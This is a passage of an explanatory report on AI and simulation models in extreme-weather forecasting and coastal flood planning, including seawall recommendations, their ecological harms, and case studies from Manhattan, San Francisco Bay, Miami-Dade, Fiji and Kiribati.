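Researchers can simulate an extreme event that has no example in the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes to the initial conditions that would send the storm into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm turned west and became more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals compared with Sandy's 940.

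*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines a "gray swan" as an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Its altered version of Hurricane Fiona is useful for a drill because staff can work through an emergency that nobody has experienced. A utility can't use it to decide how much to spend on preparing, because the method gives no probability. Random changes of similar size produced nothing close to it in 1,000 attempts. The weather model was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

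*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the probability of severe heatwaves. The French grid operator RTE paid for part of the work. The researchers start 400 runs of a physics-based climate model in early July. At intervals, a fast AI model predicts which runs are heading for a severe heatwave in August. The method copies those runs, drops many of the others, and adjusts how much each remaining run counts. If it replaces one run with four copies, each copy counts for a quarter as much as the original.

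With 400 runs, the method correctly estimated heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years in the simulated climate. The AI model was good at picking promising runs, but when the researchers used it alone to generate heatwaves, its estimates of how often they occur were wrong even for events expected about once a decade. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well the simulated climate represents the real one, so a grid operator can't assume the numbers apply to France.

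StormGen has a similar limitation. Its storms tend to be too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say their frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. The paper's claim that added scenarios cover more flood responses is also weaker than it appears. The test used altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output, and the paper reports that coverage rose from 60% to 76% in one place and from 72% to 97% in another.

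A utility that trains its own model on simulated extreme events should keep some real ones for testing. Otherwise, its tests may show only that the model matches the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how much electric heating people use in a freeze, a model trained on its output will too.

### Wider reserves

Unlike a manual check, extra generating capacity protects against a forecast error even if nobody notices it. A 5% reserve on PJM's forecast for Elliott would have been about 6,400 MW, less than the error, while a 10% reserve would have covered the error with about 4,700 MW to spare. But reserve plants can fail in the same cold that raises demand, so a reserve that looks large enough on paper may not be.

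Holding 10% all year would be wasteful, since the operator needs to widen the reserve only when the forecast is less certain. An ensemble can help by showing a wide range of temperatures. But in the station results, about half of the heat records were above every ensemble member, so an operator who sized the reserve to cover only the ensemble's range would have been unprepared for them.

### A compulsory check near the record

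A simple rule that would take little staff time is to require a manual check whenever a forecast is near or beyond the record. In a stable climate, a site with 40 years of data has a one-in-41 chance of setting a new record for a given month in the next year, because each of the 41 years is equally likely to contain the most extreme value. Across 12 monthly cold records, that is about one new record every three and a half years. Checking forecasts that come close to a record and covering several sites would add more cases, but the total should still be manageable. Heat records will be more common as the climate warms.

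The rule for when to check a forecast has to use the weather as well as the model's output. A river model that cannot predict more than 73 mm a day will never predict a flow near a record of 183 mm, so a rule based on predicted flow would never trigger a check, but one based on forecast rainfall would. PJM's demand forecast for Winter Storm Elliott was also well below its winter record, so a rule based on record demand would not have triggered a check. The warning signs were the speed of the temperature drop and the holiday weekend.

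Basing the rule on the most extreme member of an ensemble instead of the average would also help. A single member below the record low is enough to show that record cold is possible, even if the average is ordinary. This will produce more false alarms, but each will require only a review.

A rule based on record demand would have flagged PJM's forecast for Fern, but a reviewer who used the same weather forecast would probably have approved it. The rule should therefore require the reviewer to take specific steps, such as getting a temperature forecast from a different kind of model and using it to recalculate demand.

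### What a person can add

An operator's experience of extremes often covers no more years than the model's training data. Over a 20-year career, an operator has about an 18% chance of working through a year with a 1-in-100-year event, and a smaller chance of being on shift when it happens. Operators may also be reluctant to believe a figure far outside anything they have seen. If so, they would correct a record forecast towards normal, the same direction as the AI models' errors in the 2018 and 2020 tests.

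A reviewer is more likely to help by finding information the model doesn't have. The weather models described here were trained mostly on data since 1979, and many demand models use a much shorter period. Even a reviewer who has never lived through a similar storm can look up an older freeze or ask a neighbouring utility what happened in its area.

The reviewer can also ask what would happen if the forecast were wrong. In a severe freeze, nobody may be able to predict whether demand will reach 140,000 or 150,000 MW. Staff can still work out which plants they would need at 150,000 MW, how late they could start them, and what starting them would cost if demand stayed at 140,000 MW. A reviewer who can't predict the temperature any better than the model could still improve the decision this way.

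It is unknown how much such reviews improve decisions in record weather. The forecast tests described here compared models with each other and did not measure what human forecasters added. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that weather services combine several models and that meteorologists use their judgement to adjust the results, and they call for tests of the whole process. A utility could run a small test of its own by giving staff forecasts from past storms, without the outcomes, and recording whether their changes made the forecasts more accurate. It should choose storms from other regions or from before the staff were hired, so that they don't already know what happened.

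## Model studies: how a planning model comes to recommend a seawall

To advise an agency on which flood defences to build, a planning model combines flood forecasts with costs, scores each possible defence and recommends the one with the best score. It can do all of this correctly and still recommend a seawall that damages the coast. Such a wall is an example of maladaptation, a measure against climate hazards that increases harm elsewhere, later or to other people.

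Research on AI and seawalls consists largely of simulations, and no documented case has come to light of a seawall harming an ecosystem after an agency built it on an AI system's recommendation. Concern about such harm comes from related evidence, including what planning models leave out of their scores, how walls redirect water, and the ecological damage that field studies have measured beside existing seawalls.

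### From flood scenarios to a recommendation

A planning model needs hazard scenarios, a list of options, an objective function and a way to search for the best option. Each hazard scenario is a possible future with its own path of sea level rise and storms.

A planning model can have few options to choose from. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe* describes a model with ten heights for a sea defence, five elevations below which people and property would retreat, and a choice of whether to flood-proof buildings up to one metre. That makes at most 100 combinations at any one time, but the model can move from one to another as the sea rises, until 2150, so the number of possible sequences is very large. The model can't recommend an option that isn't on its list, such as restoring a marsh.

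The objective function is the quantity that the model minimises or maximises. In a sea-level model by Bhattacharya, Sharma and colleagues, the costs at each step are flood risk, maintenance of existing defences and construction of new ones. Planners typically express flood risk as the expected damage per year. *A Flood Damage Allowance Framework for Coastal Protection With Deep Uncertainty* estimates that expected damage in Manhattan could rise from $0.1 billion to about $1.6 billion a year by 2070.

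Simplifications in damage estimates can favour a wall. *Trade-offs and synergies in managing coastal flood risk* (2020) applies a model called iCOW to Manhattan. In iCOW, no damage occurs while a storm surge stays below the top of the seawall, so its estimates would omit any damage from rainwater trapped behind the wall.

Planners also discount future costs because money invested today will grow. At 2.75% a year, the rate the US Army Corps of Engineers used in Miami, a $10 million loss in 50 years counts as $2.6 million now. So even if planners put a price on a marsh, its slow disappearance may count for little against an immediate saving on construction.

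A computer could try all 100 combinations for a single year, but not every sequence of decisions under thousands of possible sea levels. Researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning for this search. A program learns by trial and error, making simulated decisions and receiving a higher reward when the total cost is lower.

Planning models often recommend seawalls, and for good reason. According to *How an economic and financial perspective could guide transformational adaptation*, studies project that protecting wealthy, urbanised coasts against this century's sea level rise will be cost-effective. That may not be true of every stretch of shore. *Nature-based solutions extend the lifespan of a regional levee system* puts the cost of conventional defences around San Francisco Bay at about $335 billion, to protect 400,000 people and $150 billion of property.

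### Manhattan's adjustable seawall

The clearest example of AI in this kind of planning is *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025), a study by researchers from Princeton, Rutgers and Tongji University of the Big U, a planned chain of seawalls in Manhattan that is already partly under construction. The researchers simulated planners who could change the defences every ten years until 2100, using the sea level observed so far and roughly 80,000 scenarios of future sea levels.

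The researchers compared reinforcement learning, which adjusted the wall as new observations arrived, with several conventional methods. One was to build a fixed wall sized for a historic 100-year flood plus projected sea level rise. Another was to raise the wall over time according to projections.

| | Moderate emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in expected cost, seawall only | 6–36% | 9–77% |
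| Further reduction with retreat and flood-proofing as options | 5% | 15% |

An adjustable wall is useful largely because the city avoids paying for height it may never need. Suppose a high wall costs $200 million today, while a low one costs $120 million, plus another $110 million if the city has to raise it later. If there is a 30% chance of that, the low wall costs $153 million on average. It is cheaper on average as long as the chance is below about 73%. The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting and assumes that the city would notice the need in time.

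Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses* explains that the researchers scored each method by adding the cost of the defences to the estimated flood damage. In its example, a $10 million seawall that allows $50 million of damage (a total of $60 million) scores worse than a $30 million seawall that allows $15 million (a total of $45 million). Neither that account nor the paper's abstract mentions any cost for lost habitat, poorer water quality or flooding on other shores. The score therefore probably excluded ecology, and the reported savings are in construction and flood damage.

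The omission may matter little in Manhattan, where seawalls already line the shore. But Michael Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, says planners elsewhere could apply the method widely. On a coast with marshes or mudflats, leaving them out of the objective function could change the ranking.

A better search can't correct an incomplete objective function and may make the problem worse. Planners who compare three designs by hand may never consider one that saves money by crossing a mudflat, where there are no buildings to buy. A program that tests thousands of designs is more likely to find it, and would count the money saved but not the harm to the mudflat.

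Golugula (2025) notes in *The Most Cost-Effective Approaches to Protect Against Rising Seas Are Flexible, Adaptable* that people, not computers, will ultimately make these decisions. A reviewer who checked only the model's arithmetic would still approve the design across the mudflat.

### A seawall that wins on an incomplete score

Suppose a town can either build a seawall or restore a marsh and put a levee (an earth bank) some distance behind it. All figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

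| | Seawall | Marsh with set-back levee |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 100 | 90 |
| Expected flood damage | 20 | 45 |
| **Total in the model** | **120** | **135** |
| Lost habitat | 25 | 0 |
| Flooding moved to neighbours | 10 | 0 |
| **Total with omitted harm** | **155** | **135** |

The model recommends the wall, which meets the stated goal of minimising the sum of construction cost and flood damage in the town. Its total for the wall is $15 million lower than its total for the marsh, so the marsh becomes cheaper once the wall's omitted harm exceeds $15 million. With the omitted harm included, the marsh is cheaper by $20 million.

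This break-even figure is useful because planners can calculate it before anyone has valued the habitat. The neighbours' flooding accounts for $10 million of the $15 million, so the marsh is the better choice if the habitat is worth more than $5 million. Ecologists who can't agree whether it is worth $10 million or $60 million would still agree on the ranking. If their estimates ran from $2 million to $60 million, the ranking would depend on the habitat's value, and the town would have to investigate it further.

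The model could have omitted costs of the marsh too. Moving the levee inland might leave farmland seaward of it. If that loss came to $12 million, the wall's omitted harm would have to exceed $27 million to change the ranking. The marsh might also protect the town less well than the model assumes. If expected flood damage were $70 million instead of $45 million, the marsh would cost $160 million in total, and the wall would rank higher even with all its omitted harm included. A reviewer who looks for missing costs only in the wall option could therefore produce another misleading score.

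### How a wall moves water around San Francisco Bay

The flooding that a seawall shifts onto neighbours is probably easier to estimate than the value of habitat. Hummel, Griffin and colleagues (2021) estimated this flooding for San Francisco Bay, using conventional simulation, in *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks*. They divided the shore into 30 segments and modelled a wall too high for any flood to cross around one segment at a time. They simulated high tides with the sea 50, 100, 150 and 200 cm above its 2010 level and estimated the damage to buildings around the bay.

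Low-lying land stores water at high tide and slows the tide through friction. A seawall removes that storage and reflects the tide back into the bay, which can raise the water elsewhere. If the sea were 100 cm higher, for example, walling off the land around Montezuma Slough would push almost 30 million cubic metres of extra floodwater onto the neighbouring segment.

A wall along the Santa Clara Valley shore, near San Jose, had the largest effect on other communities. With the sea 200 cm higher, it added $723 million of damage elsewhere in a single flood. Stanford News reports that the sea in the area is projected to rise almost seven feet (about 210 cm) by 2100. The paper gives a lower likely range of 30–104 cm, with a rise above 200 cm possible if Antarctic ice melts rapidly.

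Most of the walls still reduced total damage across the bay. A wall along the Belmont–Redwood shore increased damage elsewhere in the South Bay, but the net saving for the region was more than $1 billion at every sea level tested. With the sea 200 cm higher, however, a wall along the Napa–Sonoma shore increased total damage by $293 million, and one along the Mowry shore increased it by $194 million. Both are broad, low areas that would store a lot of floodwater without a wall.

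A wall's effect on neighbours can also reverse as the sea rises. Foster City has a levee, but water can get behind it through a channel on the neighbouring San Mateo shore. With the sea 50 cm higher, a wall at San Mateo closed that route and kept 6.5 million cubic metres of water out of the neighbouring segment. At 150 cm, the same wall added 1.1 million cubic metres. A planning model that tested only a 50 cm rise would show the wall as a benefit to the neighbours.

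Hummel and colleagues apply their results to Highway 37, which runs along the Napa–Sonoma shore. California's transport agency was considering a raised embankment for $650 million or a causeway, which would let water pass underneath, for $2.2–2.5 billion. The embankment would act much like the wall in the simulation, where one flood caused an extra $293 million of damage. Even without discounting, it would take six or seven such floods to make up the $1.55–1.85 billion difference in cost, and they would come only after a very large rise in sea level. The simulation is a strong reason to include the neighbours' losses in the comparison, but it doesn't show that the causeway is cheaper.

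Robert Griffin, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford News that there is "some incomplete cost-benefit accounting going on" in current planning. The study's own accounting is also incomplete, because it leaves out the cost of building the walls, the loss of habitat, damage to roads and power lines, and storms. Its wall segments are 5 to 75 km long, much longer than most real projects. The dollar figures are therefore better evidence that these effects can be large than of what a particular wall would cost.

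### Miami-Dade's rejected floodwall

Miami-Dade County, Florida, has already had to decide whether to accept a wall proposed by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which used conventional cost-benefit planning, not AI. The Corps normally recommends the plan with the largest net economic benefit to the nation.

Congress funded the study in 2018. In June 2020 the Corps released a draft plan and an environmental impact statement. It gave residents until 20 July to respond, according to Miami-Dade County's *The public is invited to comment on the Army Corps of Engineers'* (2020). Commercial Observer's *Army Corps of Engineers Scraps Biscayne Bay Floodwall* (2022) describes a $6 billion plan with a floodwall up to 20 feet tall along Biscayne Bay, which would have blocked access to the shore and views of it. County officials rejected the plan in 2021.

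The study resumed in 2022. Miami-Dade County says the Corps supported developing local alternatives that would also benefit the natural environment and the bay. Workshops in November 2022 and March 2023 produced two alternatives, and DredgeWire's *It's a go* (2023) reports that the county and the Corps agreed in August 2023 to refine them.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Miami-Dade Back Bay, Miami-Dade County, Florida, Coastal Storm Risk Management* (2024) presents the revised plan, which has no floodwall. For $2.66 billion, the plan would raise up to 2,052 residential buildings and flood-proof up to 403 commercial buildings and 27 critical facilities. Owners would choose whether to take part. The Corps left large storm surge barriers to a separate study, so major structures could still return.

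The revised plan is a poor investment on the Corps' usual measure, the ratio of benefits to costs. Its estimated benefits are $62 million a year and its costs are $121 million, a ratio of about 0.5. It went ahead because the Assistant Secretary of the Army approved an exception, citing social cohesion and fewer deaths in disadvantaged communities. In effect, officials judged that the benefits missing from the calculation were worth at least $59 million a year. That may be reasonable, but the Corps' report gives no dollar value for those benefits, so an outsider can't easily test the judgement.

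The plan would also leave a lot of risk in place. It covers about half of the 4,875 buildings in the areas studied and would cut their expected yearly damage by about 35% if every eligible owner took part. If only half did, and their buildings were typical, the reduction would be about 17%. Low participation is a serious concern because past efforts to elevate homes have struggled to attract owners (Schneider, 2026, *Federal Plan to Elevate Miami Homes Meets Skepticism*).

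Congress authorised this first phase in 2025, but that didn't provide the money. Miami-Dade County's *Resolution urging the United States Congress to appropriate funding to support projects* (2026), on the county commission's agenda in April, asked Congress to fund it. In August the Corps proposed a second phase, which would cost $4.5 billion and raise another 3,200 residential buildings. WLRN's *Army Corps to elevate another 3,200 homes under latest Miami-Dade storm plan* (2026) reports that the Corps hopes to send the second phase to Congress by 2028.

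The Miami case shows that a plan can get through a formal analysis with major local objections unresolved, and that dealing with them afterwards can take years. It doesn't show that the floodwall was the wrong choice, since the wall might have prevented far more damage than raising individual homes.

### Pricing ecological harm, or setting a limit

The most direct remedy is to add the missing harm to the objective function. ECO Magazine's *Coastal Management Model Plays the Long Game Against Rising Tides* reports Bhattacharya's warning that building and maintaining oversized defences emits carbon dioxide. This harm is fairly easy to include because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a planner can multiply the tonnes emitted by a price per tonne.

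Habitat prices are much less certain. A hectare of marsh that shelters young fish may be worth far more than one beside a polluted channel, and asking residents what they would pay for a hectare can give a different value from estimating the fishing income lost without it. A precise-looking price can hide this uncertainty from the person who has to approve the plan. Still, leaving the habitat out gives it a price of zero, which is usually the least defensible figure. Planners can run the model with low, middle and high prices and report where the recommendation changes.

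Even a broader goal will leave something out. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Integrate Subjective Wellbeing into Climate Adaptation Decision Making* proposes choosing flood measures for Copenhagen partly by how well they preserve people's wellbeing and access to places. A model with that goal could still give no weight to a marsh that nobody visits.

With a fixed ecological limit, the town doesn't need to put a price on the marsh. It could tell the model to reject any option that destroys more than five hectares of marsh, however much money that option saves. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues for treating ecological limits as design constraints. She also claims that, in complex and contested problems, AI systems built for narrow goals are more likely to worsen instability than reduce it. She offers this claim as a hypothesis for others to test.

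Limits suit irreversible harm, such as the loss of a species' last breeding site. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the number, which implicitly puts a dollar value on what the limit protects. If the five-hectare limit rules out a wall and the next-best option costs $200 million more, the town is treating the extra marsh as worth at least $200 million. A rigid limit could also rule out the only defence that would protect a hospital. The model should therefore report what the town gives up under each limit, so that officials can see when a limit forces a choice they would not knowingly make.

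### Showing the trade-offs

A model can also keep different kinds of harm separate and show several options instead of only the top-ranked one. The table adds two invented options to the earlier example, with money again in millions of dollars.

| Option | Construction | Expected flood damage | Marsh lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seawall | 100 | 20 | 40 hectares |
| Marsh with set-back levee | 90 | 45 | None |
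| Low seawall | 95 | 50 | 30 hectares |
| Short wall combined with marsh | 110 | 28 | 5 hectares |

The town can discard the low seawall because the marsh with a set-back levee is better on all three measures. None of the remaining three options beats another on all three, so they form what is called a Pareto front. If the model reported only the option with the lowest combined cost of construction and flood damage, officials would not see the short wall with marsh, even though it prevents most of the flooding and destroys little habitat.

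In *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies*, Garner and Keller (2017) criticise traditional methods as "often silent on tradeoffs". They reworked a simple sea-level planning model to optimise for several objectives at once, and found better solutions across those objectives than the traditional approach produced.

The main objection to showing trade-offs is that officials must still weigh flood damage against marsh, and they may do so less consistently than a formula would. A set of trade-offs also becomes less useful as planners add measures. With ten measures, almost every option will be best at something, and the town may be left with hundreds to choose from. Showing trade-offs works best with a few measures that people care about and a short list of clearly different options.

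### A wider study area and independent review

With a wider study area, the score would include flooding in neighbouring communities. In San Francisco Bay, that means simulating the whole bay before approving a wall on one shore. The extra modelling takes time and data, but the lack of authority to act on the results is a harder problem. Hummel and colleagues note that the region has no mechanism for coordinating small local plans across the bay, so a city could learn that its wall would flood others and build it anyway.

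Adding up damage across a region can also favour a plan that floods some people to protect others. With the sea 200 cm higher, leaving the Napa–Sonoma shore open to flooding would flood about 2,670 people there and spare about 2,810 elsewhere. The regional total favours leaving it open, but residents there would have good reason to object. Hummel and colleagues suggest compensating them, possibly through a regional tax, but expect local opposition even then.

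Federal funding can also distort a local comparison. In Miami-Dade, the federal government would pay 65% of construction and the county 35%. With the same split, the town in the invented example would pay $35 million for the seawall and $31.5 million for the marsh. If the town counted only its own spending and flood damage, leaving out the federal share, the seawall's advantage over the marsh would grow from $15 million to $21.5 million.

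Independent environmental review can catch harms nobody thought to put in the model. Ecologists who had no part in choosing the objective function can ask what each option would do to fish, sediment and water quality, and whether the omitted harm could plausibly exceed the break-even figure. This review is the closest equivalent in planning to checking a demand forecast against a second source. Pérez-Ortiz also recommends independent verification and continued monitoring of how ecosystems respond.

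Reviews are slow, however, and agencies often begin them after settling on a preferred option. In Miami-Dade, the environmental statement came out with the draft plan, and it took four more years to produce a plan the county would support. Reviewers would be more useful if they saw the list of options and the objective function before anyone ran the search. At that stage, adding a marsh to the list or a cost to the score might take a few weeks' work.

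## Field studies: what seawalls do to coasts

Ecologists and geographers have studied many existing seawalls, so planners can use their findings to see what a model's score leaves out. These findings apply whether a person or an AI system recommended the wall, because waves and sand respond to it in the same way.

CTCN's *Sea walls*, a guide from the UN's climate technology network, describes a seawall as a hard structure, parallel to the shore, built mainly to stop erosion and secondarily to defend against flooding. A wall can protect the land behind it from both while the shore in front of or next to it gets worse.

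### How a wall changes the shore

A wave running up a sloping beach loses energy as it climbs and as water soaks into the sand. A vertical wall reflects much of that energy back to sea. The reflected wave stirs up sand at the foot of the wall, and currents can carry the sand away, which lowers the beach.

A beach can also disappear even if the seawall reflects little wave energy. On an eroding coast, the waterline moves inland and a natural beach moves with it. If a wall holds the back of the beach in place, the beach narrows as the waterline approaches the wall. Audubon's *New Research Shows That Seawalls Leave Little Room for Birds* reports that beaches in front of walls often narrow over decades, and that the wall itself covers part of the beach as soon as it is built.

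It's hard to tell how much of the beach loss comes from reflection. People tend to build walls where the coast is already eroding, so a narrow beach in front of a wall doesn't prove that reflected waves removed the sand. This matters for design because a sloping wall reflects less wave energy but can't save a beach that was already retreating.

Walls also cut off the supply of new sand. A sandy bluff 10 metres high and 500 metres long that retreats by 20 cm a year releases 1,000 cubic metres of sand a year, which waves and currents carry along the coast to other beaches. A wall along the bluff protects the houses on top but stops that supply. *Historical area and shoreline change of reef islands around Tarawa Atoll, Kiribati* (Biribo and Woodroffe, 2013) attributes widespread erosion on South Tarawa, the most crowded part of the Pacific nation of Kiribati, mainly to human activities. It warns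 that building further onto the active beach would disrupt the movement of sand along the shore and increase erosion.

The land just beyond the ends of a seawall often erodes fastest. It receives less sand, and waves bend around the end of the wall or bounce off it onto unprotected ground. In time the sea can cut in behind the wall.

Coastal squeeze happens when the sea rises and a wall stops a marsh or beach from moving inland. Keller, Peterson and colleagues describe this effect on habitats in estuaries. Suppose a marsh is 40 metres wide, on land that rises one metre for every 100 metres inland. If the sea rises 50 cm, the zone where marsh plants can live moves 50 metres inland. With a wall at the back, the whole marsh drowns. Marshes can also grow upwards by trapping sediment. If this one gained 30 cm over the same period, the zone would move only 20 metres and half the marsh would survive.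 A reviewer therefore needs to know how much sediment reaches the marsh as well as how fast the sea is rising.

Erosion at a seawall's ends can start within months, while coastal squeeze may take decades, so an inspection a year after construction would miss much of the damage.

### What ecologists have measured

*Ecological Consequences of Shoreline Hardening* (Gittman, Scyphers and colleagues, 2016) pooled 54 studies that compared hardened shores with natural ones. Shores with seawalls had 23% lower biodiversity and 45% fewer organisms than natural shores. According to Audubon, 25 of the studies concerned seawalls. Shores with breakwaters or sloping piles of loose rock did not differ significantly from natural shores on average, though results varied widely between studies. A planning model that applied the same habitat penalty to every hard structure would therefore overstate the harm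 from rock slopes or understate the harm from vertical walls.

The 45% figure may also understate the total loss, because a wall can shrink the habitat as well as reduce the density of animals in it. If each square metre of beach held 45% fewer animals and the beach narrowed to half its width, the total number would fall by about 72%.

Birds reacted more strongly than any other group. In one of the pooled studies, Jenny Dugan, an ecologist in Santa Barbara, California, counted more than 6,800 birds along three miles of beach. Shorebirds were more than three times as abundant on stretches without walls. A walled beach has less dry sand at high tide and less food for birds.

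Some of these differences may have other causes, because walls are most common near towns, where pollution, boats and dogs also drive wildlife away. Studying shores where walls have been removed provides stronger evidence. Lee, Toft and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of shoreline armoring removal on coastal biota*, studied shores in Puget Sound, Washington, before and after restoration crews removed walls. Salt marsh, stranded seaweed, logs and small invertebrates all increased, with results evident in less than a year. The crews often added sand and native plants too, so removal may not explain all of the increase. Still, the rapid recovery suggests that the walls had caused much of the harm.

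Effects also vary with the setting. In a later review of 88 studies on sandy and muddy shores, Dugan and colleagues predicted more harm from structures that stop water than from those that only slow it, and more harm where waves and currents are strong. The evidence supported the first prediction fairly well. It was less clear on the second, though most effects where waves and currents were strong were negative. Of the 207 effects they counted, 71% were significantly negative and 22% significantly positive. This count doesn't measure the size of the overall harm, because it gives a small change in one snail species as much weight as the loss of a marsh.

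The species that gain from seawalls are mostly ones that attach to hard surfaces, such as barnacles and some seaweeds. *Habitat formation prevails over predation in influencing fouling communities* describes non-native species as more prevalent on artificial structures than on natural reefs. According to *Artificial shorelines lack natural structural complexity across scales*, walls usually support different and less diverse communities than natural rocky shores do, partly because their surfaces have fewer cracks and pools. On a muddy shore, however, a new wall could raise the number of species while the marsh declines, so a score based only on the number of species could count the wall as an improvement.

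*Recommendations for built marine infrastructure that supports natural habitats* (Paxton, Lester and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that built structures typically harm marine ecosystems overall, but that good design can reduce the harm and sometimes help habitats recover. This conclusion covers ports, fish farms and wind turbines as well as coastal defences, so it is less specific to seawalls than the 2016 figures.

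### Two walls in Fiji that held water in

At the end of 2015, a project funded by the US aid agency USAID built seawalls in two villages on Vanua Levu, Fiji's second-largest island. The wall in Karoko faces the sea, and the one in Korotasere runs along a river. *Dam(n) seawalls* (Piggott-McKellar, Nunn and colleagues, 2020), a chapter in a book edited by Leal Filho, describes what residents told the researchers two years later.

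Both walls were too short, so water came around the ends. The builders had also set the drains too high, so water from tides and heavy rain collected behind the walls. People in the front row of houses in Karoko sat above the floodwater and could see that the drainpipe was dry. One resident said, "the seawall has flooded the village, not climate change".

Some families could no longer grow vegetables to sell and had to buy them instead. In Karoko, fishing nets caught on the wall. The steps to the beach were in the middle of the wall, so people sometimes had to swim to reach them. Stones were falling out of both walls. The villages had neither the money nor the expertise to repair them, and residents saw maintenance as the job of the government and other outsiders.

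Residents said the walls reduced the force of large waves, and people in Karoko used theirs for fishing at high tide and for walks with guests. The evidence is limited to three group discussions and site visits, with only one day in Korotasere, and includes no measurements of flooding before and after construction. However, the design faults are visible on a site visit.

Both villages had welcomed the walls, and Korotasere had been asking for one for about eight years. Asking residents whether they wanted a wall would not have exposed the problem, but asking where water collects after heavy rain might have. Some planning models, such as iCOW, would not have shown it either, because they leave out water trapped behind a wall.

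### The Kiribati walls

The second phase of a World Bank adaptation project in Kiribati cost $8.7 million and ended in 2011. Donner and Webber (2014), in *Obstacles to climate change adaptation decisions*, explain how the project came to build flawed seawalls after years of planning. More than two years into the phase, which was meant to last three, the project had spent 73% of its management budget but only 4% of the money for land use, physical structures and ecosystems. Under pressure to produce something visible, it hired a new firm, which built sandbag walls to protect the airport runway and three other sites.

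The seawalls were designed to be nearly vertical, with no specific protection against erosion at the base or ends. Soon after construction, the shore eroded at the ends of some walls, and within months the president's office complained. Seven of the 12 experts who answered a question about the project's failures in 2013 mentioned the walls.

Popular Science's *Why so many climate adaptation schemes fail* describes a Kiribati seawall that merely moved erosion farther down the coast. Donner and Webber report a narrower finding, based on interviews and project documents, that erosion occurred at the ends of some walls. They also report that the walls gave at least short-term protection to important infrastructure. The case is good evidence that poorly designed ends cause local erosion, but much weaker evidence of how far along the coast the damage spread.

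The project had its own planning model, a spreadsheet called the coastal calculator. It predicted wave heights, how far waves would run up the beach and how much water would come over a wall, none of which measures erosion at a wall's ends. Its most extreme scenario was a sea level rise of 85 cm by 2100, less than half the highest estimate published in the following years. A policy officer said planners chose the medium scenario for one wall because preparing for worse ones would cost more. Donner and Webber warn that the precision of such models can create false confidence.

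The walls were also a compromise. The design was a technical improvement on the traditional one, but staff at the local public works ministry had to be able to copy it. A better wall might have failed too if nobody in Kiribati could build or repair it.

### Do walls make people feel too safe?

A wall can increase risk if it encourages people to build behind it. Suppose a wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5%. Expected damage falls by three quarters, but if the property behind the wall then quadruples, expected damage returns to its old level. A planning model that assumes no new building would underestimate the damage.

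Popular Science reports that levees in Bangladesh created a false sense of security and encouraged people to settle in dangerous areas, where later disasters killed more people. The best-known test of seawalls is a 2016 study by Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues, which compared deaths and building damage in north-eastern Japan in the tsunamis of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. Areas with walls higher than five metres generally had fewer deaths and less damage. Lower walls appeared to encourage building in vulnerable areas and worsen damage.

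The Japanese results therefore support both sides. High walls seem to have protected people even if some residents became complacent, but low walls may have attracted more development than they could protect. These results come from records of deaths and damage, which can't show what residents believed when the 2011 warning came or why some stayed.

Piggott-McKellar and colleagues argue that seawalls in Fiji give a misleading sense of security and draw attention away from longer-term solutions. In Karoko that sense of security didn't last, and people said they were as anxious as they had been before the wall was built. By then the project had spent money that could have gone towards something else.

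### Where a wall may be the best choice

Planning studies already favour walls in wealthy, built-up areas. The case for walls on atolls is different, because there is hardly anywhere to retreat to. An islet on Tarawa is typically less than 500 metres wide, between the ocean and a lagoon. Studies of nearby atolls suggest that about two thirds of the land is less than two metres above average sea level.

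Natural defences can't always replace a seawall in South Tarawa. Donner and Webber explain that mangroves give no protection against erosion in their first years and don't suit shores exposed to the open ocean. Planners there have sometimes recommended both, with walls to protect the most important buildings and mangroves to limit erosion, including erosion caused by the walls.

Walls can also give communities time to consider relocating, according to RNZ (2025), which reports that one Fijian village moved only after building a series of them. Patrick Nunn, who co-wrote the Vanua Levu study, told RNZ that walls can have important psychological benefits for people who are losing their land. He also thinks that villages on higher volcanic islands could make better use of the labour and money by moving uphill.

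Governments reached a similar position in February 2022, when they approved, line by line, the summary of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. They agreed that seawalls effectively reduce harm to people and property in the short term, but can lock communities into one course and increase their exposure in the long term unless the walls are part of a long-term adaptive plan.

Paying for such a plan is difficult. The $2.8 million budget for the next phase of the Kiribati project was meant to protect 1.6 km of shore for 25 years, but it covered maintenance for only three. A planning model that assumes a wall will stay in good condition for 25 years would overstate the wall's benefits if the maintenance money runs out after three.

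### What ecological retrofits can repair

Engineers can make an existing wall more hospitable to organisms by adding cracks, ledges and pools. Across 109 studies of such changes, all but one type increased the number or variety of organisms in at least one group, though the gains varied a lot in size.

Living Seawalls, an Australian design, uses concrete panels moulded to imitate features of a rocky shore. *Complexity–biodiversity relationships on marine urban structures* describes a trial in Sydney Harbour, where researchers attached 72 panels to a 12-metre stretch of wall in November 2018 and compared it with two plain stretches of wall and two natural rocky shores. After two years, panels with rock pools and crevices supported more species than flat ones, including some that were otherwise absent. Over the whole stretch, however, biodiversity improved low on the wall but showed no clear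 gain higher up, where the surface dries out for longer.

The trial covered less than 4% of a wall about 320 metres long. It was done at only one site, so it can't show how well the panels would do in a muddier or colder harbour. Adding live oysters is another option, but Strain, Cumbo and colleagues (2020) note in *Interacting effects of habitat structure and seeding with oysters* that most studies have tested only one type of measure at a time.

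Panels suit a harbour wall that has to stay, but they can't bring back a beach, restore the supply of sand or give a marsh room to move inland. They mostly help rocky-shore species, so an agency that destroys a marsh and installs panels has replaced it with a different kind of habitat.

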